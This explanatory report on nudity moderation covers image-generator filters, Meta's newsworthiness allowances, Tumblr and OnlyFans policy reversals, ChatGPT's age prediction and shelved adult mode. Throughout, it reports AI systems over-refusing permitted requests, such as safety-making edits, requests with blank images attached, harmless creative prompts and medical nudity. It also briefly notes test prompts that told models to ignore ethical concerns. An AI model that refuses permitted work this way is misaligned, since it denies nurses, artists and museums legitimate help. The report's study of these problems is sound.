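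Some systems in the OVERT test rely almost entirely on filters. FLUX1.1 Pro checks the finished image and returns a black one if it fails. That would explain why it refused 86.5 per cent of the harmless requests about violence but only 3 per cent of those about copyright, which is harder to detect in an image. DALL·E 3 filters both the request and the image. Stable Diffusion compares the finished image with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, mostly sexual ones.

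*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a November 2026 study of AI image editors, separates the model from the filter most clearly. Yang, Wu and colleagues ran Alibaba's open Qwen image editor on their own computers, where it refused nothing. They then sent the same requests to Alibaba's online service, which uses the same underlying model. The service returned errors for 61.9 per cent of the requests involving unsafe sexual images. Since the model alone had accepted them all, something Alibaba had added around it must have blocked them.

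Models can refuse harmless requests even without a filter. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of open models on 1,319 harmless text requests. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused 4.5 per cent of the requests on their own and 15.6 per cent when the researchers attached a blank image to each. Kimi-VL's refusal rate rose from 5.8 to 23.0 per cent. A blank image shows no body parts and gives no clue to the user's purpose, so the presence of an image was enough to make the models more cautious. These models answer questions rather than generate images, but the result suggests that a nurse who attaches a reference photograph to her image request could make a refusal more likely.

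Artists have run into both model refusals and moderation filters. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 for five weeks in 2024. When one artist asked GPT-4 to make a homoerotic poem more explicit, it replied that it couldn't help, which looks like a refusal by the model. DALL·E 3's moderation system rejected 401 of the group's 2,092 image requests.

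One of those requests was for a painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau, the French symbolist. DALL·E 3 rejected it twice and then accepted the same words. The artist guessed that the system was checking the finished picture and had twice found bare breasts. That would fit a filter on the image, since the generator draws something different each time. In another case the word "police" failed while "police officer" succeeded, which points to a filter on the text. Meta's exception for art would allow a photograph of Moreau's own painting, which shows bare breasts.

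The artists also found it harder to get pictures of women. When the researchers analysed the wording of all the requests, "female" was among the 40 words most closely linked to rejection and "male" among the 40 most closely linked to acceptance. This resembles the bias that Riccio and colleagues found in two classifiers. The overall rejection rate of 19 per cent is less informative, because the artists often repeated requests, some were trying to break the system, and some requests violated OpenAI's rules.

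A similar bias appeared in written answers. Balestri (2025), in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, submitted each of 16 requests to Google's Gemini 2.0 thirty times and compared the results with an earlier test of ChatGPT-4o. Gemini accepted 54 per cent of the sexual requests and ChatGPT 37 per cent. ChatGPT accepted 56 per cent of requests that mentioned men but only 7 per cent of those that mentioned women. The gap was smaller for Gemini, which accepted 68 per cent of requests that mentioned men and 33 per cent of those that mentioned women.

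Balestri doubted that this was progress, partly because Gemini had become more willing to answer a request about violence against a woman. Many of the requests were explicit or harmful, and each came with instructions to ignore ethical concerns, so a refusal was often correct. The study therefore provides good evidence of unequal treatment but little evidence about over-refusal. Balestri also used the public chat services, where an outsider can't easily tell a model's refusal from a filter's.

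### Whether newer systems make fewer mistakes

No study from 2026 seems to have measured how often image generators refuse requests for medical, breastfeeding or artistic nudity, though several have tested something similar.

Yang and colleagues tested two commercial image editors, one from Google and one from OpenAI, on safe and unsafe images, with nine instructions for each image. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the editor to make the image safer, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three were harmful. Google's editor blocked 14.0 per cent of the benign edits and OpenAI's blocked 11.5 per cent. The benign edits included requests to make unsafe images safer, and both editors refused about a fifth of these. An editor could therefore stop someone from covering a nude before posting it, because the original image contains nudity.

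The study's figures imply that Google's filter rejected about 11 per cent of the safe images in the main test, and OpenAI's about 7 per cent. Those images came from risky categories such as violence and sex. On ordinary photographs with neutral subjects, the rates fell to 3.6 and 0.7 per cent, so an innocent picture on a sensitive theme was several times more likely to be rejected than a picture of something else.

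For sexual themes, Google's editor accepted 65.2 per cent of all requests involving safe images, and OpenAI's accepted 60.4 per cent. A third of the instructions were harmful, so a perfect editor would have accepted 66.7 per cent. If both editors blocked every harmful instruction, Google's wrongly refused about 2 per cent of the benign ones and OpenAI's about 9 per cent. The true rates are higher if any harmful instructions got through. But the researchers chose safe images that a moderation program had rated as least risky, which probably left out most permitted nudity.

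Filters on newer models have blocked nudity that had a scientific purpose. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), researchers asked AI models to predict how people would feel when looking at photographs from collections used in psychology. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked some nude and erotic pictures, so the researchers had to repeat their comparison without them. Text questions cause less trouble. In *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared chatbot answers with advice from Greece's Institute of Child Health, ChatGPT and Gemini answered all five standard breastfeeding questions. The study doesn't show whether either would produce a picture of breastfeeding.

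On subjects other than nudity, the newest generators differ widely in how often they return a picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested them with requests about race, religion and professions. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of the requests, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 did so for 0.3 per cent. Nano Banana 2 repeatedly refused neutral requests, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. The difference evidently depends more on each developer's safety choices than on how recent its model is.

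New safeguards can also cause new mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling, found that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative requests because its safeguards misclassified them as cyberattacks. GPT Image 2 may well make fewer mistakes than DALL·E 3 did, but we can't tell from the published tests, because they use different requests and none covers permitted nudity.

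Research on safer generators often measures success in a way that hides the loss of images that the rules allow. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes a method for training a generator to avoid nudity. The researchers tested it with 4,703 requests likely to produce inappropriate pictures and used NudeNet to count the exposed body parts. The count fell from 646 with the original model to 15 with the retrained one. They reported this as an improvement in safety, but acknowledged that such strict suppression might affect related subjects. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) also uses NudeNet, and counts a picture as exposed if the program detects any one exposed body part with at least 50 per cent confidence. By either measure, a correct drawing of a mastectomy could count as a failure if the other breast was visible.

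Replacing the body-part detector with an AI model that can describe a scene doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reproduces one such model's assessment of a generated image. The model correctly described a white statue of a nude woman but marked the image as a violation because the statue's breasts and buttocks were visible. Either the model's instructions had no exception for sculpture or the model failed to apply one.

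## Exceptions decided case by case, and who gets them

Some pictures fit none of a platform's exceptions, although few people would want them removed. Meta's specialists can leave such a picture up by granting an allowance. The Brazilian breast cancer post didn't need one, because the rule, read correctly, already permitted it. A picture that does need an allowance has to reach someone with the authority to set the rule aside, and most users can't make that happen.

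### The napalm photograph

Nick Ut took "The Terror of War" for the Associated Press in June 1972. The picture, which won a Pulitzer Prize, shows children fleeing a napalm attack in South Vietnam. One of them, nine-year-old Kim Phuc, is naked. In August 2016 Facebook deleted the photograph from a Norwegian author's page, according to *Facebook apologizes for removing 'napalm girl' photo* (2016).

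The dispute grew when Facebook emailed Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, and demanded that it remove the picture too. Aftenposten refused and made the demand public in a front-page editorial on 9 September. Index on Censorship's *Facebook undermines media freedom by removing Vietnam War photo* (2016) supported the newspaper. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph, and Facebook deleted her copy as well. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook had by then removed many copies and suspended some of the accounts that posted them.

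Facebook removed the "napalm girl" photograph under its ban on child nudity, and said that in some countries such an image might even qualify as child pornography (Cremer, 2016, *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo*). The removals were correct under the rule as written, so a better classifier or a better-trained reviewer would have made no difference. Later that day, Facebook restored every copy it knew it had removed. It said the value of sharing an image of such historical importance outweighed the value of removing it (Rediff, 2016, *Facebook reverses move to censor 'napalm girl' photo*).

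A general exception would have been hard to write because thousands of reviewers would have had to decide which pictures of naked children were historically important, and a mistake could have left images of abuse online. Judging one famous photograph was much safer, but Facebook did so only after pressure from a national newspaper and a head of government.

### Who receives newsworthiness allowances

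In October 2016, Facebook executive Patrick Walker told a meeting of Norwegian editors that the company had changed its escalation process so that controversial images would surface faster. He also promised it would allow more items that people found newsworthy, even if they broke the rules, according to Reuters' *Facebook Will Remove Fewer Pictures in Wake of Vietnam Photo Flap* (2016). Meta still calls this a newsworthiness allowance.

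Meta's specialists weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm, according to the company's *Our approach to newsworthy content*. They ask whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or voices a view under political debate. They also consider circumstances such as an election, a war or the lack of a free press. A "narrow" allowance covers one post, while a "scaled" one can cover something that many people share, such as a phrase. The specialists can add a warning screen or limit a post to adults.

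| Year ending 1 June | Allowances documented | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | Not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

These figures cover all of Meta's rules, not only the one on nudity, yet 44 allowances in a year is fewer than one a week. By comparison, Instagram reversed more than 100,000 nudity removals in one quarter of 2020. Scaled allowances can each cover many posts, but the practice is still tiny compared with ordinary moderation.

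Politicians received 45 per cent of the allowances in the latest year, up from 13 per cent two years earlier. Meta says it doesn't presume that anything a politician posts is newsworthy. But its test favours political debate, so politicians would get many allowances even if the specialists treated everyone alike. Meta doesn't report how many posts the specialists turned down, so outsiders can't compare a politician's chances of an allowance with anyone else's.

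In one of Meta's own examples, a federal deputy in Brazil posted about a fire at a historic cinema and criticised the government for neglecting the building. The post included a clip from the film *Xica da Silva* in which female nipples are visible. Meta allowed it because the deputy was discussing the film's artistic value and criticising public policy. A film student who posted the same clip to discuss its costumes, without a political argument, would probably have the post removed.

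### Four posts of bare-chested women

Meta also grants "spirit of the policy" allowances when a strict reading of a rule would go against its purpose. The Oversight Board examined both kinds of allowance in its June 2025 decision on images of indigenous women. All four posts broke the ban on visible female nipples, and none fell under a published exception.

Two of the posts showed Himba people in Namibia. In July 2024 an Instagram user, apparently a tourist, posted a photograph of two women in traditional dress, and a classifier removed it. Another user posted a video of a Himba man dancing, with bare-chested women behind him. A classifier sent the video for review, but nobody looked at it until it had attracted more attention and the classifier flagged it again. A reviewer then removed it. Both users appealed, and reviewers upheld the removals.

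In March 2023, a Brazilian political party posted a picture of Yanomami women on Instagram, with text praising the government's efforts against illegal mining on Yanomami land. A reviewer removed it. The party complained to a personal contact at Meta, and the company's specialists restored the post as newsworthy.

The remaining post came from a German newspaper, which used a photograph of a bare-chested woman holding a child to promote an article on Facebook. The article described what an American journalist had learned about parenting while visiting a Mayan village in Mexico. Two reviewers found a violation, but Meta kept the post up under the spirit of the policy. The woman was apparently not Mayan, since the same picture appears in online collections about the Karo people of Ethiopia and the Maya have no comparable tradition of nudity.

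| Post | Account | Meta's final decision | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himba photograph | Apparent tourist | Remove | Restore |
| Himba dance video | Private user | Remove | Restore |
| Yanomami photograph | Political party | Keep as newsworthy | Keep |
| Karo woman with Maya article | Newspaper | Keep under the spirit of the policy | Remove |

Meta's decisions depended heavily on who had posted the image. It saw no sign that the Himba women had agreed to have their pictures shared, and thought the users had posted them for personal reasons. It saw no sign of consent in the Yanomami picture either, but decided that the political subject outweighed the risk. In the newspaper's case, Meta assumed that a news outlet would have used a photograph taken with consent and meant for publication.

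The Board paid more attention to the pictures. The women in the Himba photograph look straight into the camera from close by, and the user had posted other photographs in which they appeared together. The video seemed to show a public performance. Meta's internal guidelines included a test of whether the nudity was customary and socially accepted. It is among the Himba, and the Board found that Meta hadn't followed the guidelines. The Board accepted that agreeing to a photograph doesn't always mean agreeing to its distribution, but thought these signs of consent were enough.

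The Board's members disagreed about the photograph of the Karo woman. The majority thought the newspaper had probably known that she wasn't Mayan and had chosen an unrelated nude image anyway. In their view, this misrepresented her culture and harmed her privacy and dignity, whether or not she had agreed to being photographed. The minority replied that consent could be presumed because nudity is customary among the Karo, who have often let people photograph them. They blamed the mix-up on a third party and found no evidence of bad motives at the newspaper.

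The minority has the better argument about motive, since the majority only inferred what the newspaper knew. But an honest mistake affects the woman the same way a deliberate one would. Even if she was happy to appear in a photograph of her own people, she might not have agreed to illustrate an article about another people.

### Why ordinary users couldn't get an allowance

Both posts that Meta kept up came from accounts in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra review to prevent mistakes. Ordinary reviewers can't grant allowances, and Meta hadn't instructed or authorised them to find and escalate posts that might deserve one. The two users' appeals over their Himba posts went to people who could only confirm that nipples were visible.

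The Yanomami post got extra review under cross-check, but a reviewer still removed it, so the party also needed its contact at Meta. Meta acknowledged to the Board that granting allowances only when a case is escalated can lead to unequal enforcement.

The extra attention didn't make Meta's judgements reliable either. The Board ordered Meta to remove the newspaper's post, which had reached Meta's specialists, and to restore two posts that hadn't reached them before Meta removed them.

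Users can't easily find out how to join cross-check. In a March 2026 update on the Board's recommendations, Meta said it was still working on its eligibility criteria and would publish them when they were final. It wanted to distinguish accounts it protects for human rights reasons from those it includes for business reasons. Some accounts are on the list because Meta has wrongly removed their posts before. An artist might qualify that way, but only after Meta had wrongly removed enough of their work to notice the problem.

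The chance that a deserving post gets an allowance is the chance that it reaches the specialists multiplied by the chance that they approve it. In an invented example, the specialists approve 90 per cent of the deserving posts they see, but only 1 per cent of deserving posts from ordinary accounts reach them, so 0.9 per cent of those posts get an allowance. Approving every deserving post they see would raise that figure only to 1 per cent, while getting half of the posts to them would raise it to 45 per cent. When so few posts reach the specialists, getting more posts to them helps far more than improving their decisions.

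### A published exception for specialists to apply

The Board recommended that Meta publish the exception its specialists were already using. It allowed pictures of bare-chested indigenous women if the pictures reflected an accepted custom and didn't misrepresent it. But Meta would apply the exception "on escalation only", so ordinary reviewers still couldn't use it.

Meta kept its criteria in confidential guidelines, so neither the tourist nor the Himba women could have known that an allowance existed. If the exception were published, people could find it, and they wouldn't have to show that a picture of daily life was newsworthy or educational. The Board also thought that a company that keeps granting the same allowance should consider writing it into the rule, and Meta had said that specialists dealt with cultural nudity repeatedly.

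One objection is that this leaves the bottleneck in place. A user could read the new exception, post a picture that met it, have a classifier remove it, and then appeal to a reviewer who had no power to apply the exception. In earlier cases, the Board had doubted that escalation-only rules were effective. It defended this one by arguing that judging custom and consent takes more context than reviewers normally have, and that a clear exception was still better than an unpublished allowance.

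The Maya/Karo post supports the Board's caution, because a reviewer with only a few seconds is unlikely to notice that a woman belongs to a different people from the one in the caption. But reviewers could escalate such pictures instead of deciding on them. The Board suggested that Meta teach them to do this when they see hashtags, location tags, body paint, jewellery or ceremonial objects. It also suggested special appeals for indigenous people, who might want Meta to restore a picture or remove one.

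These suggestions would improve access more than publication would, but the Board left them out of its formal recommendation, which it said it would consider implemented once Meta had updated the public rule. Meta could therefore comply fully without giving ordinary reviewers a way to escalate a picture.

Meta had warned the Board that its enforcement technology made new nudity exceptions difficult. The Board answered that Meta already had to recognise acts of protest. In its August 2025 reply, *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, Meta agreed to "explore" adding details about the allowance and marked the recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility". It gave the same status in its March 2026 update and described the work as in progress. The exception was still missing from the public rule in November 2026.

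### AI permissions that depend on the account

AI developers have less need for this kind of allowance. OpenAI's model already has the discretion to judge context during the conversation, which Meta reserves for specialists. For example, a request for a drawing of Himba dress doesn't need an exception that names the Himba.

In AI, unequal access to exceptions comes from permissions attached to accounts. For example, an operator can ask OpenAI for lighter image filtering, but a ChatGPT user can't. OpenAI could also relax its erotica rule for an approved customer, but it doesn't seem to have published a way for a hospital or museum to apply.

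Meta's allowances concern particular content, so specialists have to review what somebody wants to post. Account permissions depend on who is asking, so the developer checks each person once instead of checking every request. This is quicker, but it can't help an ordinary user with a good reason for one unusual request.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Age is the status that affects the most people. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, what time of day the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they have given.

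An October update to OpenAI's help page also mentions the topics a user often discusses. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may treat people as teenagers even if they entered an adult's date of birth. When the system can't confidently determine a user's age, OpenAI gives them the teenage version. That version has been a separate product since August and is described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

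OpenAI's list of what the teenage version limits doesn't mention medical or artistic nudity, so an adult placed in that version by mistake can't tell whether a refused drawing was too explicit for everyone or only for teenagers. The August changes don't settle this, because they mainly concern relationships. One of them, described in *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), bans romantic language.

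Adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or an identity document. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, OpenAI says it never sees the image and learns only whether the person is an adult. Some users objected anyway, and one said they would delete their account rather than send a selfie. This route is still much fairer than Meta's, because an adult doesn't need a friend at the company to use it.

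Outsiders don't know how often the system classifies adults as minors. For the opposite error, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the same rate across all of them would mean about 12 million mistakes. The 12 per cent figure may be out of date, since OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

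There are complaints about adults being classified as minors, but no published rate of how often this happens. TechRadar thought the system was most likely to misjudge people with new accounts, late-night habits or an interest in subjects teenagers ask about. A nurse who works nights and writes leaflets for schools could fit that description, although OpenAI hasn't said how much weight the system gives each signal.

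Even a low error rate among adults could put many of them in the teenage version. Suppose 1,000 accounts belong to 900 adults and 100 minors. If the system misses 12 per cent of the minors, it places 88 of them in the teenage version. If it also misjudges 5 per cent of the adults, it adds 45 adults, who make up about a third of that version's users. If it misjudges only 2 per cent, it adds 18 adults, about a sixth of the users. OpenAI could catch more minors by demanding stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but it would misplace more adults. Its policy of treating doubtful cases as minors already favours catching minors over placing adults correctly.

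Passing ChatGPT's age check currently gives adults misclassified as minors the same rules as other adults, but no extra permissions. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, and the company planned to launch this "adult mode" in early 2026 (Becher, *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, 2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed it in January and that the company later postponed it indefinitely. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

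### A nurse, an artist and a museum

A nurse with an ordinary account doesn't need special status to ask for a drawing of breast cancer symptoms for a leaflet. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies her as a teenager, she can prove her age but not her profession. If a filter blocks the finished drawing, proving her age may not help, because the drawing may have been blocked for showing a bare breast. She can try again or reword the request, but she can't explain the leaflet to a specialist.

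An artist who wants an explicit drawing is in a weaker position. No published test separates art from erotica, so the artist depends on how the model classifies the request. Verifying their age doesn't settle the question, and neither does becoming an operator, because operators can't lift the erotica rule. On Instagram, specialists might at least have considered the particular work, though this was unlikely. OpenAI doesn't seem to offer a similar review for a single image.

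A museum might do better on Facebook than with an AI model. It may have a contact at Meta or a place in the company's cross-check program, and its paintings and sculptures fall under a published exception. With an ordinary ChatGPT account, it has the same standing as any other adult user. This equal treatment is fairer to a small gallery, and the museum shouldn't need special standing for most historical nudes, since OpenAI's rule explicitly includes historical and artistic contexts.

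The museum's hardest request might be to repair a scan of a damaged print of Ut's photograph. The picture isn't sexual, so OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors shouldn't apply. A filter might still block it because it shows a naked child, and most people would want the filter to be cautious. Facebook was able to settle its 2016 dispute over the photograph by approving that one image and restoring the copies it had removed. An AI developer could similarly teach its filters to recognise the photograph, but it would first have to learn of the refusal, which only the museum would have seen.

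## Why enforcement shifts and rules are reversed

In April 2014 a Facebook user in Spain posted an animated video that taught women how to check their breasts for cancer each month. It showed a bare breast, advised viewers when to see a doctor and drew fewer than 500 views. Nine years later Meta removed the video for nudity, although the company's rule allowed visible nipples for breast cancer awareness. The user told the Oversight Board that "if they were male breasts, nothing would have happened." Meta restored the video after the Board raised the appeal with the company, according to the Board's *Breast Self-Exam*.

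Facebook left the video up under its 2014 rule but later removed it, although the written rule had probably become more permissive by then. In 2014, the public exceptions covered mastectomy scars but not breast cancer awareness in general, which the rule listed by about 2018.

This may be a case of enforcement drift. In a reversal, the company changes the rule itself or drops a change it has promised. The person whose picture disappears may not notice the difference, but after drift she can point to the rule and ask for a correction, while after a reversal she has to persuade the company to change the rule back.

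### How an old video can fall foul of an unchanged rule

Meta gave no reason for the removal, and the Oversight Board called the reason unclear. Several routine changes could have caused it. A classifier typically scores each item for how likely it is to break a rule, and the company sets the score above which its system acts. The table shows three possibilities with invented numbers. In the first two, the video's score starts at 0.85 and the removal threshold starts at 0.90.

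| Change | Effect on the video | Effect on other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta retrains the classifier | Its score rises to 0.93 | Some pictures that used to stay up come down, and some that used to come down stay up |
| Meta lowers the threshold to 0.80 | Its old score of 0.85 is now enough for removal | More posts come down, and none that used to come down stays up |
| Meta scans old posts for the first time | It gets its first score, 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.90 | Old posts disappear, while Meta treats new ones as before |

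The scan is plausible because Facebook relied more on users' reports in 2014, so its classifiers may never have scored many posts from that time. Platforms also keep digital fingerprints of removed images to find copies. If a reviewer wrongly removed another copy of the video and Meta stored its fingerprint, the system could have deleted this one too. A user may also have reported the video, and each new review is another chance for a permitted post to be wrongly removed. But hardly anyone was watching it, so an automated cause is more likely.

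Small shifts in enforcement can affect many people because platforms hold so many old posts. If a new classifier classified one picture in a thousand differently from the previous one, a scan of 100 million pictures would change the outcome for 100,000. Many of the owners would not have looked at those posts in years.

A company can also change a threshold on purpose. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would raise the confidence level its systems required before removing content. If Meta hadn't announced this, outsiders would have seen only that fewer posts were being removed under the same rules.

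### Tumblr's ban and partial retreat

Tumblr, a blogging site founded in 2007, had long tolerated pornography. On 3 December 2018 its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced that it would ban adult content two weeks later. The rule covered photographs and videos of human genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of a sex act, including drawings. It exempted written erotica, breastfeeding, birth, mastectomy, gender confirmation surgery, political and newsworthy nudity, and nudity in art such as sculptures and illustrations.

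Tumblr began with most of the exceptions that Facebook had taken ten years to write. The exceptions didn't prevent mistakes, because Tumblr used a classifier to sort through years of existing posts. The classifier flagged harmless pictures with no nudity, and even some images that Tumblr had published as examples of what it still allowed. Users could appeal to a human reviewer, but someone with a large archive might have had to appeal many posts one by one. AI developers who start with a good list of permitted contexts, as OpenAI did in 2025, could make similar mistakes when they enforce it.

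Apple had removed Tumblr from its App Store in November 2018, after images of child sexual abuse got past Tumblr's filters. Tumblr had always banned such images, and D'Onofrio said people shouldn't confuse them with the new policy. The timing still suggests that Apple's decision played a part. Tumblr's owner, the telecoms company Verizon, also had a commercial reason for the ban, since many advertisers avoid appearing beside pornography. In April 2018, an American law, FOSTA, had made websites liable for knowingly facilitating prostitution, which made it riskier to host sexual material that a company couldn't check.

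Visits to Tumblr fell by nearly 30 per cent between December and February. Verizon sold the site to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, in 2019. In early 2022 Tumblr settled with New York City's human rights agency, which had investigated whether the ban discriminated against gay and transgender users. Tumblr agreed to revise its appeals process and to have an expert look for bias in its moderation. Legal pressure can therefore lead a company to correct its enforcement as well as tighten it.

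Tumblr allowed nudity again in November 2022, with labels that let users hide it, but kept its ban on explicit sex. Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, had said in September that Tumblr wouldn't go back to allowing pornography because of Apple's rules, the credit card companies' hostility to such material, and the difficulty of checking the age and consent of the people shown. The change left artists and nursing mothers much better off than in 2018, but did little for people who had used Tumblr for pornography. It also moved Tumblr's boundary from visible body parts to explicit sex, close to where OpenAI put its own in 2025.

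### Banks, app stores and age laws

OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, reversed a ban before it took effect. On 19 August 2021 it said it would ban sexually explicit material from October, while still allowing some nudity, and attributed the decision to its banks and payout companies. Its founder, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that banks had been rejecting the company's transfers. Mastercard was also about to require adult sites to verify the age and consent of everyone shown, but Stokely said the requirement had not influenced the decision.

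Performers who depended on the site protested. On 25 August OnlyFans suspended the ban and said it had secured the assurances it needed. The protest may have helped by showing the banks and the company how much business they would lose. But if the banks had held out, OnlyFans could not have paid its performers, however much it sympathised with them. The breastfeeding campaigners had an easier target, because Facebook could change its rule by itself.

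Apple has similar power over any company that depends on iPhone users. Its rules forbid pornographic apps but let an app built around users' posts, such as X, show some adult material if it is hidden by default and users turn it on through the app's website. A chatbot that writes erotica on request fits this exception less easily, because the adult material comes from the app's own model instead of other users.

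Payment companies have already put pressure on AI services. Civitai, a site where people share image generators and the pictures they make with them, tightened its rules in April 2025 to satisfy payment companies. It still lost card payments in May because its payment processor objected to AI-generated adult content. Civitai is a website as well as an AI service, so the case doesn't show that a payment company would treat OpenAI the same way. OpenAI is a far larger customer, which gives it more bargaining power, but it has less reason to fight over erotica because it earns most of its money elsewhere.

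Governments are also adding rules. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Under such a law, a company that permits pornography has to be good at estimating ages as well as classifying images.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI publicly reversed its position on erotica without changing its written rule. In August 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that he was proud the company hadn't given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar". In October he promised that verified adults would get erotica in December. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, also objected. Altman replied by comparing the plan to the age limits on R-rated films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam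 Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

OpenAI then postponed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In March it shelved the feature without setting a new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, and people around the company gave further reasons.

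One obstacle was technical. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce explicit material reliably. When the engineers trained the models on sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. A developer may therefore find it harder than a platform to reverse a strict rule. Tumblr could restore nudity in 2022 by no longer removing it, while OpenAI had to teach its models to write one kind of sexual material without producing another.

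OpenAI's advisers worried about users' mental health. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach" while the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees asked how erotica served OpenAI's mission. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a risk to OpenAI's reputation. According to The Next Web, the investors' objection may have been decisive.

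Age checks were the remaining problem. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's age prediction was wrong for about 10 per cent of users, while The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gave a figure of 12 per cent that counted only minors mistaken for adults. The second figure is a better measure of the danger, because an adult mistaken for a teenager would only lose access to erotica. An error rate that OpenAI could accept for ordinary conversations was much harder to defend for pornography, especially as several American states had passed or proposed laws on age checks.

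None of the reported reasons involved an app store or a payment company. Investors had a similar interest in avoiding trouble, but unlike OnlyFans's banks, they couldn't stop the product from operating. The history of platform disputes therefore predicts the outcome here better than it predicts the cause. A company that earns little from sexual content gives it up when keeping it puts something more valuable at risk, regardless of who is applying the pressure.

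The Decoder reported that OpenAI had discussed cancelling the project. In September 2026, A Crítica described it as postponed but not cancelled, and mentioned competing priorities and the different laws of the countries where ChatGPT operates. The rule against erotica stayed in the Model Spec throughout, although anyone following Altman's posts would have seen two reversals.

### When a new model is looser than the last

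In December 2025, the month Altman had promised for the adult mode, ChatGPT's new model, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused requests for sexual writing less often, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI hadn't intended the change and added safeguards around the model to counteract it. The company found that the change had no effect on other kinds of banned sexual content and no material effect on users it knew to be minors.

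This is the clearest example of enforcement drift in an AI model, because the developer identified the change and treated it as a fault. It also shows how easily outsiders could misread such a change, since a user who got a more explicit story that month could reasonably have thought the adult mode had arrived.

OpenAI measures this kind of change with deliberately difficult conversations, many based on cases that earlier models handled badly. The score is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. The table shows the results for sexual content from *GPT-5.6*, a safety report OpenAI published in August 2026. The test for under-18s applies stricter standards.

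| Version of ChatGPT's model | General test | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.914 | 0.971 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.974 | 0.984 |

On the general test, the May update cut the failure rate from 16.4 to 1.1 per cent, but by August the rate had risen to 8.6 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Sol's decline in performance since June was statistically significant, and added a filter to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. It announced no change to the erotica rule between May and August. The model's own behaviour therefore changed substantially in both directions while the rule stayed the same, although the filters may have hidden much of this from users.

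Scores have changed in other versions too. OpenAI reported "light regressions" on disallowed sexual content when it replaced GPT-5 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, close to an earlier model's 0.933. Low scores can be misleading, though. In the same report, GPT-5.5 did badly on hateful content, but OpenAI found that the test had penalised it for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

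The scores also don't measure over-refusal. A model that refused every request would get a perfect 1.000, so the improvement in May could have come from better judgement or from refusing more of everything. Better judgement would help the nurse who wants a drawing of breast cancer symptoms, while broader refusal would block the request. OpenAI sometimes considers both errors, as when it reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that it applied limits for under-18s more consistently (OpenAI gave this as an overall finding, not one about nudity).

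By contrast, the smaller GPT-6 Luna seems to have got worse. Its reported score for sexual content with under-18 users was 0.904 in October 2026, compared with 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the remainder is read as failures, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6 to 9.6 per cent.

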